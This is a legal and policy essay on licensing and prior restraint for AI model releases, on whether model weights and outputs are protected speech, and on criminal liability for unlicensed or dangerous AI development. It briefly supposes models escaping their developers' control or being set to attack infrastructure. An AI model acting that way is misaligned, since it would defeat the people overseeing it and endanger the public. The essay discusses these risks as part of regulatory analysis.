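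Licensing of the English press continued, on and off, until 1695. Emerson, in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), describes an act of 1662 that allowed only twenty master printers and required a licence to print, import or sell a book. When the House of Commons refused to renew the system, it complained about house searches and restrictions on trade, but did not discuss whether unlicensed printing was good in principle. The authorities continued to punish seditious libel, more often than before.

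Blackstone turned the end of press licensing into a principle. He generally preferred preventive justice to punishment, but he took the opposite view for the press. Its liberty, he wrote, "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications", and anyone who published something illegal had to take the consequences. Some Americans later argued that the First Amendment gave no more protection than this. In the twentieth century, the Supreme Court settled that the amendment also limits punishment after publication.

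The Supreme Court first used the rule to strike down a statute in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, an antisemitic weekly that had accused Minneapolis officials of tolerating a gangster's rackets. A state court permanently barred its publishers from producing such a paper, and the Supreme Court reversed that order by five votes to four. The ruling left officials whom the paper had defamed free to sue for libel, but not to block future issues.

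The dissenters objected that this was nothing like licensing, since the paper had published nine issues without asking anyone's permission. Emerson concedes that they were formally right. But in practice, a publisher whom a judge could jail without a jury trial would show doubtful articles to the judge first, and the judge would become a censor. A power to shut down AI models could have a similar effect if developers, fearing an order, informally cleared each release with the official who could order a shutdown.

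Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for exceptions in *Near*, including obscenity, incitement to violence and the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. The government cited national security in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study. The Supreme Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurrence that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, treats those words as the test for a ban on publication.

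A federal judge found a danger of that kind in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979) and barred the magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University counts this among the few prior restraints on the American press. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing the information, so no higher court reviewed the order. A regulator could face the same problem if it blocked one company's model and a rival then published the weights of a similar one.

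### Why refusal in advance is thought worse

The rule against prior restraint concerns how a government controls publication: it may punish some publications that it may not block. This distinction makes sense only if blocking has dangers of its own. Emerson attributes most of these dangers to how officials behave.

A prosecutor who wants to punish an author has to gather evidence, spend money and persuade a jury. A licenser can suppress the same work with "a simple stroke of the pen", and the author must then fight the decision. Licensers also have reasons to refuse. Their careers depend on finding things to stop, and they hear more from people who want a work suppressed than from the scattered readers who would have enjoyed it. An AI regulator might care little about stopping models for its own sake but, like the psychiatrists Steadman studied, would get more blame for a bad approval than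 for a bad refusal.

Secrecy makes these habits hard to correct. People can read a published book and decide whether a government is prosecuting it fairly, but few learn why a licenser refused a manuscript, and hardly anyone can check the reasons. With AI, officials could reduce this problem by letting independent testers examine a blocked model under secure conditions and publish their findings.

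A licensing law also changes what a court decides. In an ordinary prosecution, the state has to prove that the publication itself broke the law. When the charge is publishing without a licence, the only issue is whether the publisher had one, as in Berthelet's case. A developer who released a harmless model without approval would likewise be guilty, and no jury would consider whether the model was dangerous.

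Emerson acknowledges that some publishers like licensing because it tells them what they can print without risking prison. An AI company might value approval for the same reason. But Emerson thinks licensing harms society, because cautious people accept the official's view and bolder people never get to test it.

One part of the argument against prior restraint is much weaker for AI. Emerson sees an advantage in later punishment because it lets the work reach the public and enter debate first. People can answer a false accusation, and a court can award damages for it. But if a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps people make a pathogen, the danger comes from circulation itself. American law already makes some allowance for this difference. Freedom Forum's *Prior Restraint* lists among the exceptions speech that could cause irreversible harm when no later punishment would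 protect anyone.

### Jeffries's objection

John Jeffries, an American law professor, argued in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983) that courts had applied the label "prior restraint" so inconsistently that it "no longer warrants use as an independent category" of free speech law. Michael Meyerson quotes this among several attacks on the doctrine. Critics point out that the threat of prison also stops people from publishing, and is meant to. An editor who could be jailed under a statute for printing a story may drop it, just as if a judge had forbidden it.

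Scordato (1989) argues that the usual justifications for distinguishing prior restraint from later punishment are incoherent, and suggests that punishment may do more damage. An injunction (a court order forbidding something) silences the few people it names, while a criminal law threatens everybody. If the threat of prosecution deterred 1% of 10,000 writers, it would silence 100 people, while an injunction might silence one. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, also thinks that preferring punishment to injunctions reduces free speech. Michael Meyerson replies that nobody can measure whether a weak threat to many people does more harm than a strong threat to a few, and he would rather oppose both.

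The objection is persuasive about injunctions. It also raises a fair concern about AI penalties, because fines as heavy as those in the FRONTIER Act could keep a model off the market as effectively as a refusal of approval. But it is a weak defense of licensing, which applies to everyone, as a criminal law does, and stops each unsuccessful applicant as firmly as an injunction. Release approval is a form of licensing, so the distinction between prior restraint and later punishment is still useful here, even if courts have stretched it too far elsewhere.

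Michael Meyerson also defends the rule against prior restraint because it separates the powers of government. The Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced press licensing, issued the rules for printers and then tried and sentenced those who broke them. An AI agency that wrote the safety tests, judged the results and fined developers would combine similar functions, unless an independent court could review its actions.

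### The Freedman safeguards

American courts allow some licensing of expression. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Maryland law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. Maryland admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction because the law lacked three safeguards.

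Under the *Freedman* rule, officials must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film, and they must do so within "a specified brief period". Maryland's board had no time limit. Henry VIII's government had set one in 1546, when it gave licensers two days to decide on each book. Officials may keep a film off the screen while a court considers it, but only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.

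The court must also decide promptly. In the one reported Maryland case that gave a timetable, the first ruling took four months and the final one six, and the exhibitor had to bring the appeal. The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model, which provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had stated their cases and a decision within two days of the hearing.

The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The justices had evidence that Maryland's censors needed checking, since the state's highest court had overturned the board in all three reported cases. Exhibitors probably appealed only when they had a strong argument, so these few reversals do not show that most refusals were wrong. But an exhibitor who had an equally strong argument and could not afford to appeal would have been unable to show the film.

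The Court also held that people may challenge a licensing scheme even if they never applied for a licence and would have received one if they had. If the same rule applied to release approval, a developer with a harmless model could challenge the whole system.

Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court rejected Chicago's film ordinance, partly because nothing in it assured a prompt court decision. According to an encyclopedia article, *Prior Restraint and Censorship*, such procedural demands and the industry's voluntary ratings helped end film censorship in the United States. Release approval for AI models may also be hard to sustain under such demands. A judge can watch a film in two hours, but a judge reviewing a refused model would need expert evidence about tests that specialists dispute.

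The sharpest conflict would be over the burden of proof. For protected expression, *Freedman* rules out the reversed burden that Malgieri and Pasquale want, but it lets the state require everyone to submit their work. A similar AI law could require developers to hand over the model and all their test results. This would address most of the concern that companies know more than regulators, and officials would still have to prove that the model is dangerous.

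### Is a model speech?

The rule against prior restraint applies only if a release-approval law restrains expression. The source code and research behind a model, the weights that largely make it up, and the text and other outputs it produces may differ in legal status.

The leading cases on source code concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein, an academic, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence before sharing it. He argued that this kept him from teaching and publishing his own work. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a district court agreed that code could be speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal decision as refusing the same protection to object code, the version a machine runs. The Supreme Court never considered the case, and the decision does not bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court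 held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because people write them, discuss them and teach them in university courses. That protection would not rule out all regulation. Courts have upheld restrictions on software that breaks copy protection, on exports of nuclear reactor simulations and on files for 3D-printed guns, mostly because the government was regulating what the software did.

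Mark and Scher think model weights probably get no protection as speech, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one and because the numbers, much like object code, instruct a machine instead of informing a reader. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts are functional even though its architecture expresses something. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since a law against distributing a compressed film file would plainly restrict the film even though nobody can read the file's data. Mark and Scher mention a related objection, that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court may be unable to separate function from expression.

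Model outputs have a better claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker with rights of its own, because the Supreme Court extended free speech to corporations on the ground that they are associations of people. But a person who uses a model to write an essay is speaking with the help of a tool. Readers also have rights, and the Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda even though the foreign writers had no First Amendment claim. Mark and Scher reply that a sound doesn't become speech just because someone listens to it, and that somebody must intend to communicate.

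The first court to consider whether a model's output is speech left the question open. A mother had sued Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the output was speech, and the parties later settled, as Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* Lyons argues that many outputs deserve First Amendment protection. TechFreedom also defends protection in its advocacy paper *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), because it fears that governments will otherwise shape what models tell people about history and current events. A 2026 lawsuit invoked a separate protection for informational materials.

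If a model's outputs are speech, it may not matter much that its weights are not. An order that keeps a model off the market prevents everything users would have written with it, nearly all of it lawful. *The Saturday Press* won partly because Minnesota had tried to suppress future issues. A developer could make the same complaint about future outputs, although a court might answer that the developer's customers can use other models.

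Research papers have the strongest claim to protection from prior restraint, because they are ordinary writing and courts have long protected academic freedom. Papers from commercial laboratories may receive somewhat less protection.

| | Protection, according to Mark and Scher | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and algorithms | Probable | Courts also consider what the code does |
| Weights | Improbable | A court may find them inseparable from outputs |
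| Outputs | Probable, as the user's speech | The first court to face the issue did not decide it |
| Research papers | Strong for academic work, probable for commercial work | Commercial research may get less protection |

### Would release approval survive?

Mark and Scher think release approval would probably survive a court challenge even if models are speech. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, which forbids a publication outright, from an administrative one, which requires permission through a regular process. Courts accept administrative restraints if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The last three requirements come from *Freedman*. Clear standards prevent an official from refusing a licence out of dislike for the applicant or the message.

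A court would then consider whether the law depends on content. A ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based because it singles out a subject, while a ban on broadcasting any public service announcement after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. Content-neutral rules need only pass intermediate scrutiny, meaning they must be substantially related to an important government interest. They may not need the procedural safeguards. Courts have treated highway safety and saving energy as important enough interests, so preventing AI catastrophes should qualify easily.

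Content-based rules face strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than it needs to. Mark and Scher admit that some safety tests would probably fall under this standard, because a test for instructions on making a biological weapon examines what the text says. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that such a rule can survive. In that case, an organisation wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two groups that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a law against giving such groups material support, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States.

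*Holder* shows that preventing an uncertain future harm can be a compelling interest, but it otherwise gives less support to release approval. The law in that case was a criminal prohibition, so no official had to approve the teaching in advance, and it covered support to groups that the government had already named. A developer releases a model to millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Mark and Scher themselves expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

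Mark and Scher also take seriously the objection that safety tests could accidentally become censorship. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can alter its answers on unrelated subjects, and some research has found that safety training increases political bias. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that asks users to change the subject when they bring up the Tiananmen Square protests. The contrast is real, but it depends on how precisely the law is written. If the law let officials block a model for being "harmful" without defining the word, they could demand political changes and call them safety measures.

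Other areas of law could be a bigger obstacle to release approval than free speech. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find that no agency has such authority over AI releases. They consider the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on securing supplies for national defence, a risky substitute because it is meant to increase supplies, not to restrict products. Congress would have to pass a new statute to require release approval.

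Even with a statute, the agency might be too slow. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and 90 more in a final review. That adds up to seven to eight months, not counting drafting. Separate approval to collect information from companies can take over 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review and public comment. The exemption would help tests keep up with models, but outsiders would lose their best chance to say that a test was badly designed. As a compromise, Congress might let the agency adopt an urgent test immediately and invite comments while it was in force.

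The Constitution also requires fair procedure when the government takes away something a person is legally entitled to. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. An AI developer could probably demand a hearing before losing its licence, except in an emergency. A developer applying for its first licence has a weaker claim, because a hope of approval is not an entitlement. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licences that expire unless renewed. They also advise regulators to record why they refuse particular companies, since a developer singled out for no rational reason could claim unequal treatment.

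Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models, so their prediction that courts will agree warrants some caution. They base it on decisions about films, permits and ordinary software, and no court has yet ruled on release approval for a model.

### Classifying AI research

They are much less confident about making AI research secret, though they consider it sound policy. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has restricted certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone, including a private researcher, produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". An AI version might forbid scientists from publishing a training method until officials declassified it.

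This would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable danger, and clear procedures alone would not be enough. The judge in the *Progressive* case could rely on the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they doubt a court would accept speculation instead. They advise against blanket bans on research. A law that covered only, for example, a method for removing a model's safeguards against weapons work would have a better chance of being upheld, though the government would still need evidence about that method.

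The law would let officials block a dangerous model more easily than a paper about how to build one. This difference can be justified because somebody has to learn from a paper or be persuaded by it before it does any harm, and other scientists can use it to find defences, whereas a model can carry out a task for a user who understands none of the science.

Secrecy would also be harder to enforce than it was for nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs materials that governments control, while AI methods can spread by email to anyone with enough computing power to use them. Trials for leaks are awkward too, because prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets to prove their case.

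Scientists can keep dangerous results secret without a law requiring it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues held back several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Voluntary secrecy raises no First Amendment problem, but it depends on every important researcher taking part, which is less likely when many companies compete to publish or sell.

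### Is a licence worse than a ban?

In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) responds to Malgieri and Pasquale by calling a licence for chatbots "even more problematic than mandatory prohibition". Prohibition here means rules against harmful content, such as China's, under which a company can enter the market but is penalised if its chatbot breaks them. Zhang expects a licence to shut out newcomers and protect established companies.

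Zhang's argument is about markets rather than the First Amendment, but it resembles the case against press licensing, which also protected a small group of approved printers. Zhang thinks competition already pushes companies to reduce hateful, biased and false output because customers dislike it, so strict rules would add little and might produce a "SorryGPT" that apologises instead of answering.

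This is a good argument against licensing chatbots for accuracy or politeness. It is weak when applied to the dangers release approval is usually meant to address, because someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the chatbot that refuses least, and competing developers could supply one. Zhang accepts that markets handle some problems badly, including breaches of privacy and sexual deepfakes.

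The argument also does not show that licensing is worse than banning chatbots altogether. Huddleston warns in *No, We Shouldn't Ban AI Chatbots* that a complete ban would damage innovation and speech. A licence would at least let some products through. A ban does have the advantage of treating every company alike, and legislators have to defend it to voters who have lost something they use. With a licence, an official can favour one company over another, and few people will notice.

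### If models are not speech

Courts may eventually decide that neither weights nor outputs are speech. Congress could then, without meeting the *Freedman* conditions, treat models like drugs and require developers to prove them safe. Most of Emerson's reasons for opposing prior restraint would still apply, because they concern how officials behave, whatever is being licensed. An official who can refuse a model in advance has little to lose by refusing and may never have to explain the decision in public.

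The danger of political pressure might grow if model outputs had no legal protection. A regulator could ask a developer to change how its model discusses an election, and the developer would have no First Amendment defence. A legislature could guard against this by letting the regulator refuse approval only for named dangers, as Amodei proposes.

A licensing law could also copy two of the *Freedman* safeguards, the deadline for a decision and the prompt court hearing, with little loss of safety if the licensing office had enough staff. The hearing would let a judge correct the office's mistakes while the model was still worth releasing.

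The burden of proof is harder to settle. It is fair to make officials prove the danger before they block a release if the company could still withdraw the model afterwards. There is a stronger case for making the company rebut the evidence of danger when it plans to publish the weights, which it could not later withdraw, but only after the model has failed a relevant test.

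## Making unlicensed or dangerous development a crime

A developer that loses nothing by releasing a model without approval may not bother to apply, so a licensing law needs a penalty. Suppose an unapproved release would earn a company $100 million and officials have a 50% chance of catching it. On average the company would pay half the fine, so a fine below $200 million would not deter it if it cared only about profit. A start-up may not have $200 million, in which case fines fail for the same reason Shavell says damages do. A legislature can threaten the executives with prison instead. In *The Institutional Logic of Preventive Crime*, Cuéllar (2015) argues that people routinely misunderstand the preventive role of criminal enforcement, which he examines alongside environmental, health and national security regulation.

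Punishment also raises a moral question, because a court that convicts someone is blaming them, whereas an official can refuse a permit without thinking that the applicant has done anything wrong. In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011; reviewed in Ferzan's *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, 2013), Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch hold that people have "a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals". They would punish only conduct that is both wrongful and harmful, though they count conduct that leads to harm indirectly. The comparison with quarantine may therefore justify stopping a careful developer whose model turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot justify convicting them.

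### Crimes that need no harm

In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, the philosopher Husak calls an offence nonconsummate if people can commit it without causing harm. Many familiar crimes are nonconsummate. The table gives an everyday example of each main type and an inferred AI counterpart.

| Type of offence | Everyday example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Shooting at someone and missing | Setting a model to attack a power grid, which holds |
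| Endangerment | Driving round a blind bend on the wrong side of the road | Releasing a model despite strong evidence that it is dangerous |
| Conspiracy | Agreeing with a friend to rob a shop | Agreeing with a customer to build a model for an attack |
| Preparation | Entering a house in order to steal | Breaking into a data centre in order to copy model weights |
| Possession | Having burglar's tools | Holding the weights of a banned model |
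| Acting without a licence | Keeping a gun without a permit | Training a large model without permission |

Attempt and conspiracy offences always refer to some further crime, so the harm the law is meant to prevent is clear. Husak points out that most possession offences don't refer to a further crime, which leaves people guessing at their purpose. A ban on training AI models without a licence has the same problem. Its purpose might be to prevent epidemics, protect jobs or stop cheating in schools, and only some of these could justify prison. A legislature creating such a crime should therefore state which harm the crime is meant to prevent.

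Carvalho reports that Ashworth and Zedner, who also studied preventive offences, found eight ways in which crimes depart from the traditional combination of harm and culpability. In an earlier article, which Ferzan quotes, Ashworth argued that taking just any step with a bad intention should not be a crime. Such a law would punish people who might still change their minds, and would give the police considerable power over individuals. For an attempt, Ashworth would require an act close to the completed crime, with a high level of culpability and commitment. By that standard, a company that orders chips for an unlicensed training run has not done enough to deserve punishment.

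### Attacks and endangerment

In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the British legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes two kinds of wrong that can be involved in nonconsummate offences, which do not require harm to occur. An attacker intends to cause harm, while someone who endangers others creates a significant risk of harm without intending any. Attackers show hostility to their victims even if, like some contract killers, they feel no hatred, whereas people who culpably endanger others show indifference to them. If nobody is hurt, the attacker has failed, but the person who only took a risk may be relieved.

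AI developers who release dangerous models almost always belong in the second group, because the product succeeds commercially whether or not anyone misuses it. It would be wrong to charge them with something like attempted murder, but prosecutors may have no suitable charge to bring instead. Duff notes that neither English nor American law has a general crime of endangerment to match the law of attempts. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, does cover recklessly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury. English law covers only particular kinds of danger.

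A legislature could fill the gap by making it a crime to recklessly release a dangerous model, but it would then have to say which risks it is reckless to take. Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, complains that American statutes based on the Model Penal Code typically describe the offender's state of mind without saying what risks the law prohibits. Drivers have long experience of what counts as dangerous, but developers have little to go on when they decide, for example, whether a 2% failure rate on a biology test is acceptable.

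### Harm that depends on someone else's choice

If a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, the terrorist chooses to make it. Simester and von Hirsch ask when the law can fairly hold the person who made such a harm possible responsible for it. In their view, that person must be normatively involved in the later wrong, for example by encouraging it or advising how to do it. A high probability that others will misuse something is not enough, they argue, because each of us has a right to answer only for our own actions.

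For products, they propose judging a supplier's responsibility by the product's core function. A car has legitimate uses, so a dealer is not responsible if a buyer uses one as a getaway car. A military flamethrower has no legitimate uses, so supplying one expresses support for using it. In borderline cases, they would require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use. A general-purpose AI model is much more like a car, even if one of its abilities is dangerous. A model trained only to design pathogens would be more like the flamethrower.

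In *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms*, Baker also wants to limit punishment for merely influencing other people's crimes. One of Baker's examples is the "broken windows" theory, which has been used against beggars on the ground that criminals take their presence as a sign that an area is unpoliced. The beggar has no part in any later robbery, so it seems unfair to punish begging because of it.

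Ferzan thinks that Simester and von Hirsch let too many people off. In an example she takes from Michael Moore, nobody has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes, even if they neither encourage the mugger nor want the attack. Ferzan would ask instead whether the risk was unjustifiable, given what the person knew and their reasons for acting. She admits that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still say which risks are justified.

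Ferzan's approach seems better for AI. A company with millions of users can be fairly sure that a few of them will look for ways to hurt people, so their choices are a foreseeable part of the risk it takes. The core-function test would excuse the company even if it knew that its model gave those users complete instructions for a weapon.

### Husak's five limits

One of the five limits Husak proposes on nonconsummate offences is that the harm the law aims to prevent must itself be a crime when someone causes it on purpose. Laziness is not a crime, for example, so the state may not punish drug use on the ground that it makes people lazy. A law against risking an epidemic passes this test because deliberately spreading a deadly disease is a crime. Fear of unemployment might justify a tax, but it could not justify imprisoning a developer, because replacing workers with machines is not a crime.

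The offender must also be highly culpable with respect to the final harm. The clearest case is someone who wants the harm to happen. Husak leaves open whether someone who sells a gun for profit, knowing that the buyer may use it in a crime, is culpable enough.

The forbidden conduct must make the harm more likely. Common sense may be enough to show this for attempted murder, but Husak wants empirical evidence where it isn't. He would also let defendants show that their own conduct added no risk. For AI, prosecutors would need evidence that models trained above the threshold are more dangerous than those below it, and a developer could respond with tests of its own model.

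The conduct must be close enough to the harm. Making it a crime to get drunk in a bar would go too far, because many drinkers take a taxi home. More tentatively, Husak suggests that a person who gives up the plan in time should escape liability, like someone who takes an illegal weapon to hand it to the police.

### Breaking a fair rule

These limits seem to rule out many laws that people accept. Suppose a woman drives with slightly more alcohol in her blood than the law allows. She knows from tests that this amount does not affect her driving, so she endangers nobody. Duff and Marshall (2015) argue in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* that the state may still have good reason to punish her.

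They describe a direct and an indirect route to making something a crime. The direct route starts from conduct that is wrong because it harms or endangers people, such as driving while too drunk to steer. The indirect route starts from a regulation. The state may regulate an activity to prevent harm, and the regulation may have to cover some people who would do no harm. For example, if drivers could exceed the speed limit whenever they knew it was safe, overconfident drivers would exempt themselves. Citizens have a duty to obey a regulation that is well designed and does not burden them unreasonably, so breaking it wrongs their fellow citizens even when it is not dangerous.

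Duff and Marshall apply the same reasoning to a person who keeps a gun without a licence but is as safe as any licensed owner. They also consider exempting expert drivers who pass an advanced test. The exemption would still impose a rule, because the experts would have to take the test, and if they had to pay for it, rich drivers could pay to avoid limits that bind everyone else. AI regulators would face a similar complaint if they let developers that could afford elaborate testing take a faster route.

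The argument applies well to licensing, since developers may overestimate the safety of their own models just as drivers overestimate their skill. But the burden is much heavier, because a developer may lose months of revenue while waiting for a license, whereas the driver gives up a glass of wine. The state would have to show that the wait was reasonable before it could say that going ahead without a license was wrong.

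Their account also limits the sentence. A driver convicted of exceeding the alcohol limit should not get a longer sentence for being impaired unless the prosecution has proved that she was. A court could punish a developer for training without a licence, but not as though it had nearly caused an epidemic. This partly answers Emerson's worry that nobody in a licensing trial considers whether the work itself was dangerous. The jury still would not consider that, but a conviction would not imply that the work was dangerous.

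### Training without a licence and harming no one

Imagine that a developer knowingly trains a model without the required license, using twice the computing power that triggers the requirement. The developer keeps the model on a secure server, tests it thoroughly and correctly concludes that it is harmless.

Duff and Marshall would see reason to convict this developer of breaking the rule, if the rule was fair. The only fault they would require is that the developer knew, or should have known, that it was over the threshold, and the model's safety would be no defence.

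Simester and von Hirsch would probably convict too. Ferzan illustrates the question with Mario Andretti, the racing driver, who could safely exceed the speed limit. Simester and von Hirsch argue that legislators must choose between a rule that covers too many people and one that covers too few, and that people often misjudge their own safety. They also argue that opting out of a rule that benefits everyone is selfish, and that other drivers rely on Andretti to keep to the limit.

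Ferzan is not persuaded. Even if legislators cannot write a narrower rule, a court could acquit someone it knows is harmless. People who calculate correctly have not made the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. Calling them selfish assumes that the rule should apply to them, which is the point in dispute. And if Andretti frightens other drivers, the state should punish the risk he actually creates. Ferzan allows that breaking a rule might be wrong if it undermines the rule for everyone else. Driving at 100 miles an hour in traffic might do that, but running a red light on an empty road would not.

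An unlicensed developer could be more like the driver in traffic. If its rivals learned that it had gained six months by skipping the licence, they might skip theirs too, and some of them would be less careful. A developer that trained a model purely for research and never sold it would put much less pressure on its rivals.

Husak would probably acquit the developer, because it can show that its model added no risk, and because training is still some way from causing harm when the developer can test, restrict or delete the model afterwards. The main difficulty is that the model could be stolen. If the server were badly protected, training the model would itself create a danger that later caution could not remove.

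### Publishing weights that someone later uses in an attack

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a year later a stranger uses them to attack a hospital's computers. The developer did not want this and had no contact with the attacker.

Simester and von Hirsch would not impute the attack to the developer, since the model has many legitimate uses, though they might if the company had advertised it to criminals. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) would call the developer an enabling agent and the attacker an intervening one. Duff and Marshall are more open to holding the enabler responsible. They suggest that citizens may have a duty to consider how their conduct could help others to commit crimes, for example by leaving a gun in a parked car. Because people disagree about how far this duty extends, Duff and Marshall expect a prudent legislature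 to write specific rules, such as how to store a gun. A rule on publishing weights would likewise specify what the duty requires of developers, and a developer that broke it could be guilty whether or not an attack followed.

Without such a rule, the verdict depends on what the developer knew. If its tests had shown that the model could break into hospital networks unaided, Ferzan would have grounds to convict it of taking an unjustified risk. If careful tests had found nothing, the attack was bad luck. Because Husak requires that the conduct increase the risk, the developer could also argue that its model made little difference if ten equally capable ones were already free to download. That argument becomes less convincing if every publisher relies on it.

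Two identical companies might publish equally dangerous models, only one of which is ever misused. If the crime is taking the risk, both companies are guilty. Many legal systems still punish people more severely when harm or actual danger results. In Germany, for example, driving while too drunk to drive safely carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the driver actually endangers someone.

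### Hiding a failed safety test

Finally, suppose a company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The company reports no problems to the regulator, gets its licence and releases the model. So far nobody has been hurt.

This company is the easiest to convict. It deceived an official, which is wrong whatever one thinks of licensing, and it knowingly took a risk. The risk was serious, even though a failed test does not prove that a model is dangerous. In the worked example on false positives, 85% of the models that failed were safe, but the company did not know that its model was one of them, which left a 15% chance that the model could help to kill thousands of people. Duff and Marshall hold that someone who drives round a blind bend on the wrong side has driven dangerously even if the road turns out to be empty, because the driver took a chance on it.

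Husak might let the company prove that the test was mistaken, which would be a defence to endangerment but not to lying. Simester and von Hirsch would look at what the test was for. If it had shown that the model might escape its developer's control, the harm would not depend on another person's choice. If it had shown that criminals could misuse the model, the problem of imputation would arise again, and deception would be the safer charge.

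Ferzan objects to punishing people who can still decide not to cause harm. A man who buys burglar's tools for a planned break-in may yet stay at home. The state may stop him, as one may stop an aggressor, but should not punish him for a choice he has not made. By the same reasoning, officials could block the release as soon as they discovered the hidden test, but could not convict the company of endangering the public until it released the model.

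None of these writers discussed AI developers, so the verdicts below are inferences.

| | Unlicensed training, no harm | Published weights, later attack | Hidden failed test, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simester and von Hirsch | Probably guilty, if the rule is fair | Not guilty, unless it encouraged misuse | Guilty of deception, and perhaps of endangerment |
| Duff and Marshall | Guilty, if the rule is fair | Guilty if it broke a fair rule on publication | Guilty |
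| Husak | Not guilty, if it added no risk | Unclear, unless it wanted the attack | Guilty of deception, and of endangerment unless the test was wrong |
| Ferzan | Not guilty, unless it undermined the rule | Guilty if it knew the risk was unjustified | Guilty once it releases the model |

### Fines and prison in current bills

American frontier AI laws rely on financial penalties, such as New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated breach. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on them, with prison only for people who wilfully defy an emergency order. The lack of harsher penalties fits CSIS's finding that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones became law.

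The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, a bill, comes closer to a criminal licensing law. It would require a licence for "high-risk" AI systems and prohibit some systems altogether. The state could impose civil or criminal penalties where the act authorises them. If the act sets no specific penalty for a breach, the maximum is a civil penalty equal to the offender's gain or the damage caused, whichever is greater. Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced the bill in January 2025, after a similar one in 2023. LegiList's *A 3356* (2025) shows it still in committee, with no action since 7 January 2026.

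That default penalty would only weakly deter breaches that do little damage. If a company gained $100 million from a breach, did no more than $100 million of damage and had a 50% chance of getting caught, it would expect to pay at most $50 million, so it would still expect to profit. A developer that had trained a model without selling it or harming anyone might owe nothing, unless the bill set a specific penalty for unlicensed training.

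A Tennessee bill goes much further and would make it a felony to train certain models. According to an article in the National Law Review, developers could be prosecuted merely for training a model capable of ordinary chat or voice interaction. The article adds that developers rarely control how customers later adapt their models, so the bill raises the problem of holding them responsible for other people's choices as early as the training stage. In Britain, the House of Lords agreed on 19 March 2026 to add a crime of operating an "unsafe" chatbot to the Crime and Policing Bill, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The reported maximum sentence is five years in prison, though that figure comes from legal commentary, not the parliamentary record. The offence concerns running a chatbot, so a developer could train one without committing it.

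### Should non-compliance alone be a crime?

The main practical argument for punishing mere non-compliance is that it is easy to prove. Prosecutors would need to show only that a company trained a large model without a licence. To prove endangerment, they would have to persuade a jury that the model was dangerous, using tests that experts dispute. Companies that expect such prosecutions to fail may take more risks.

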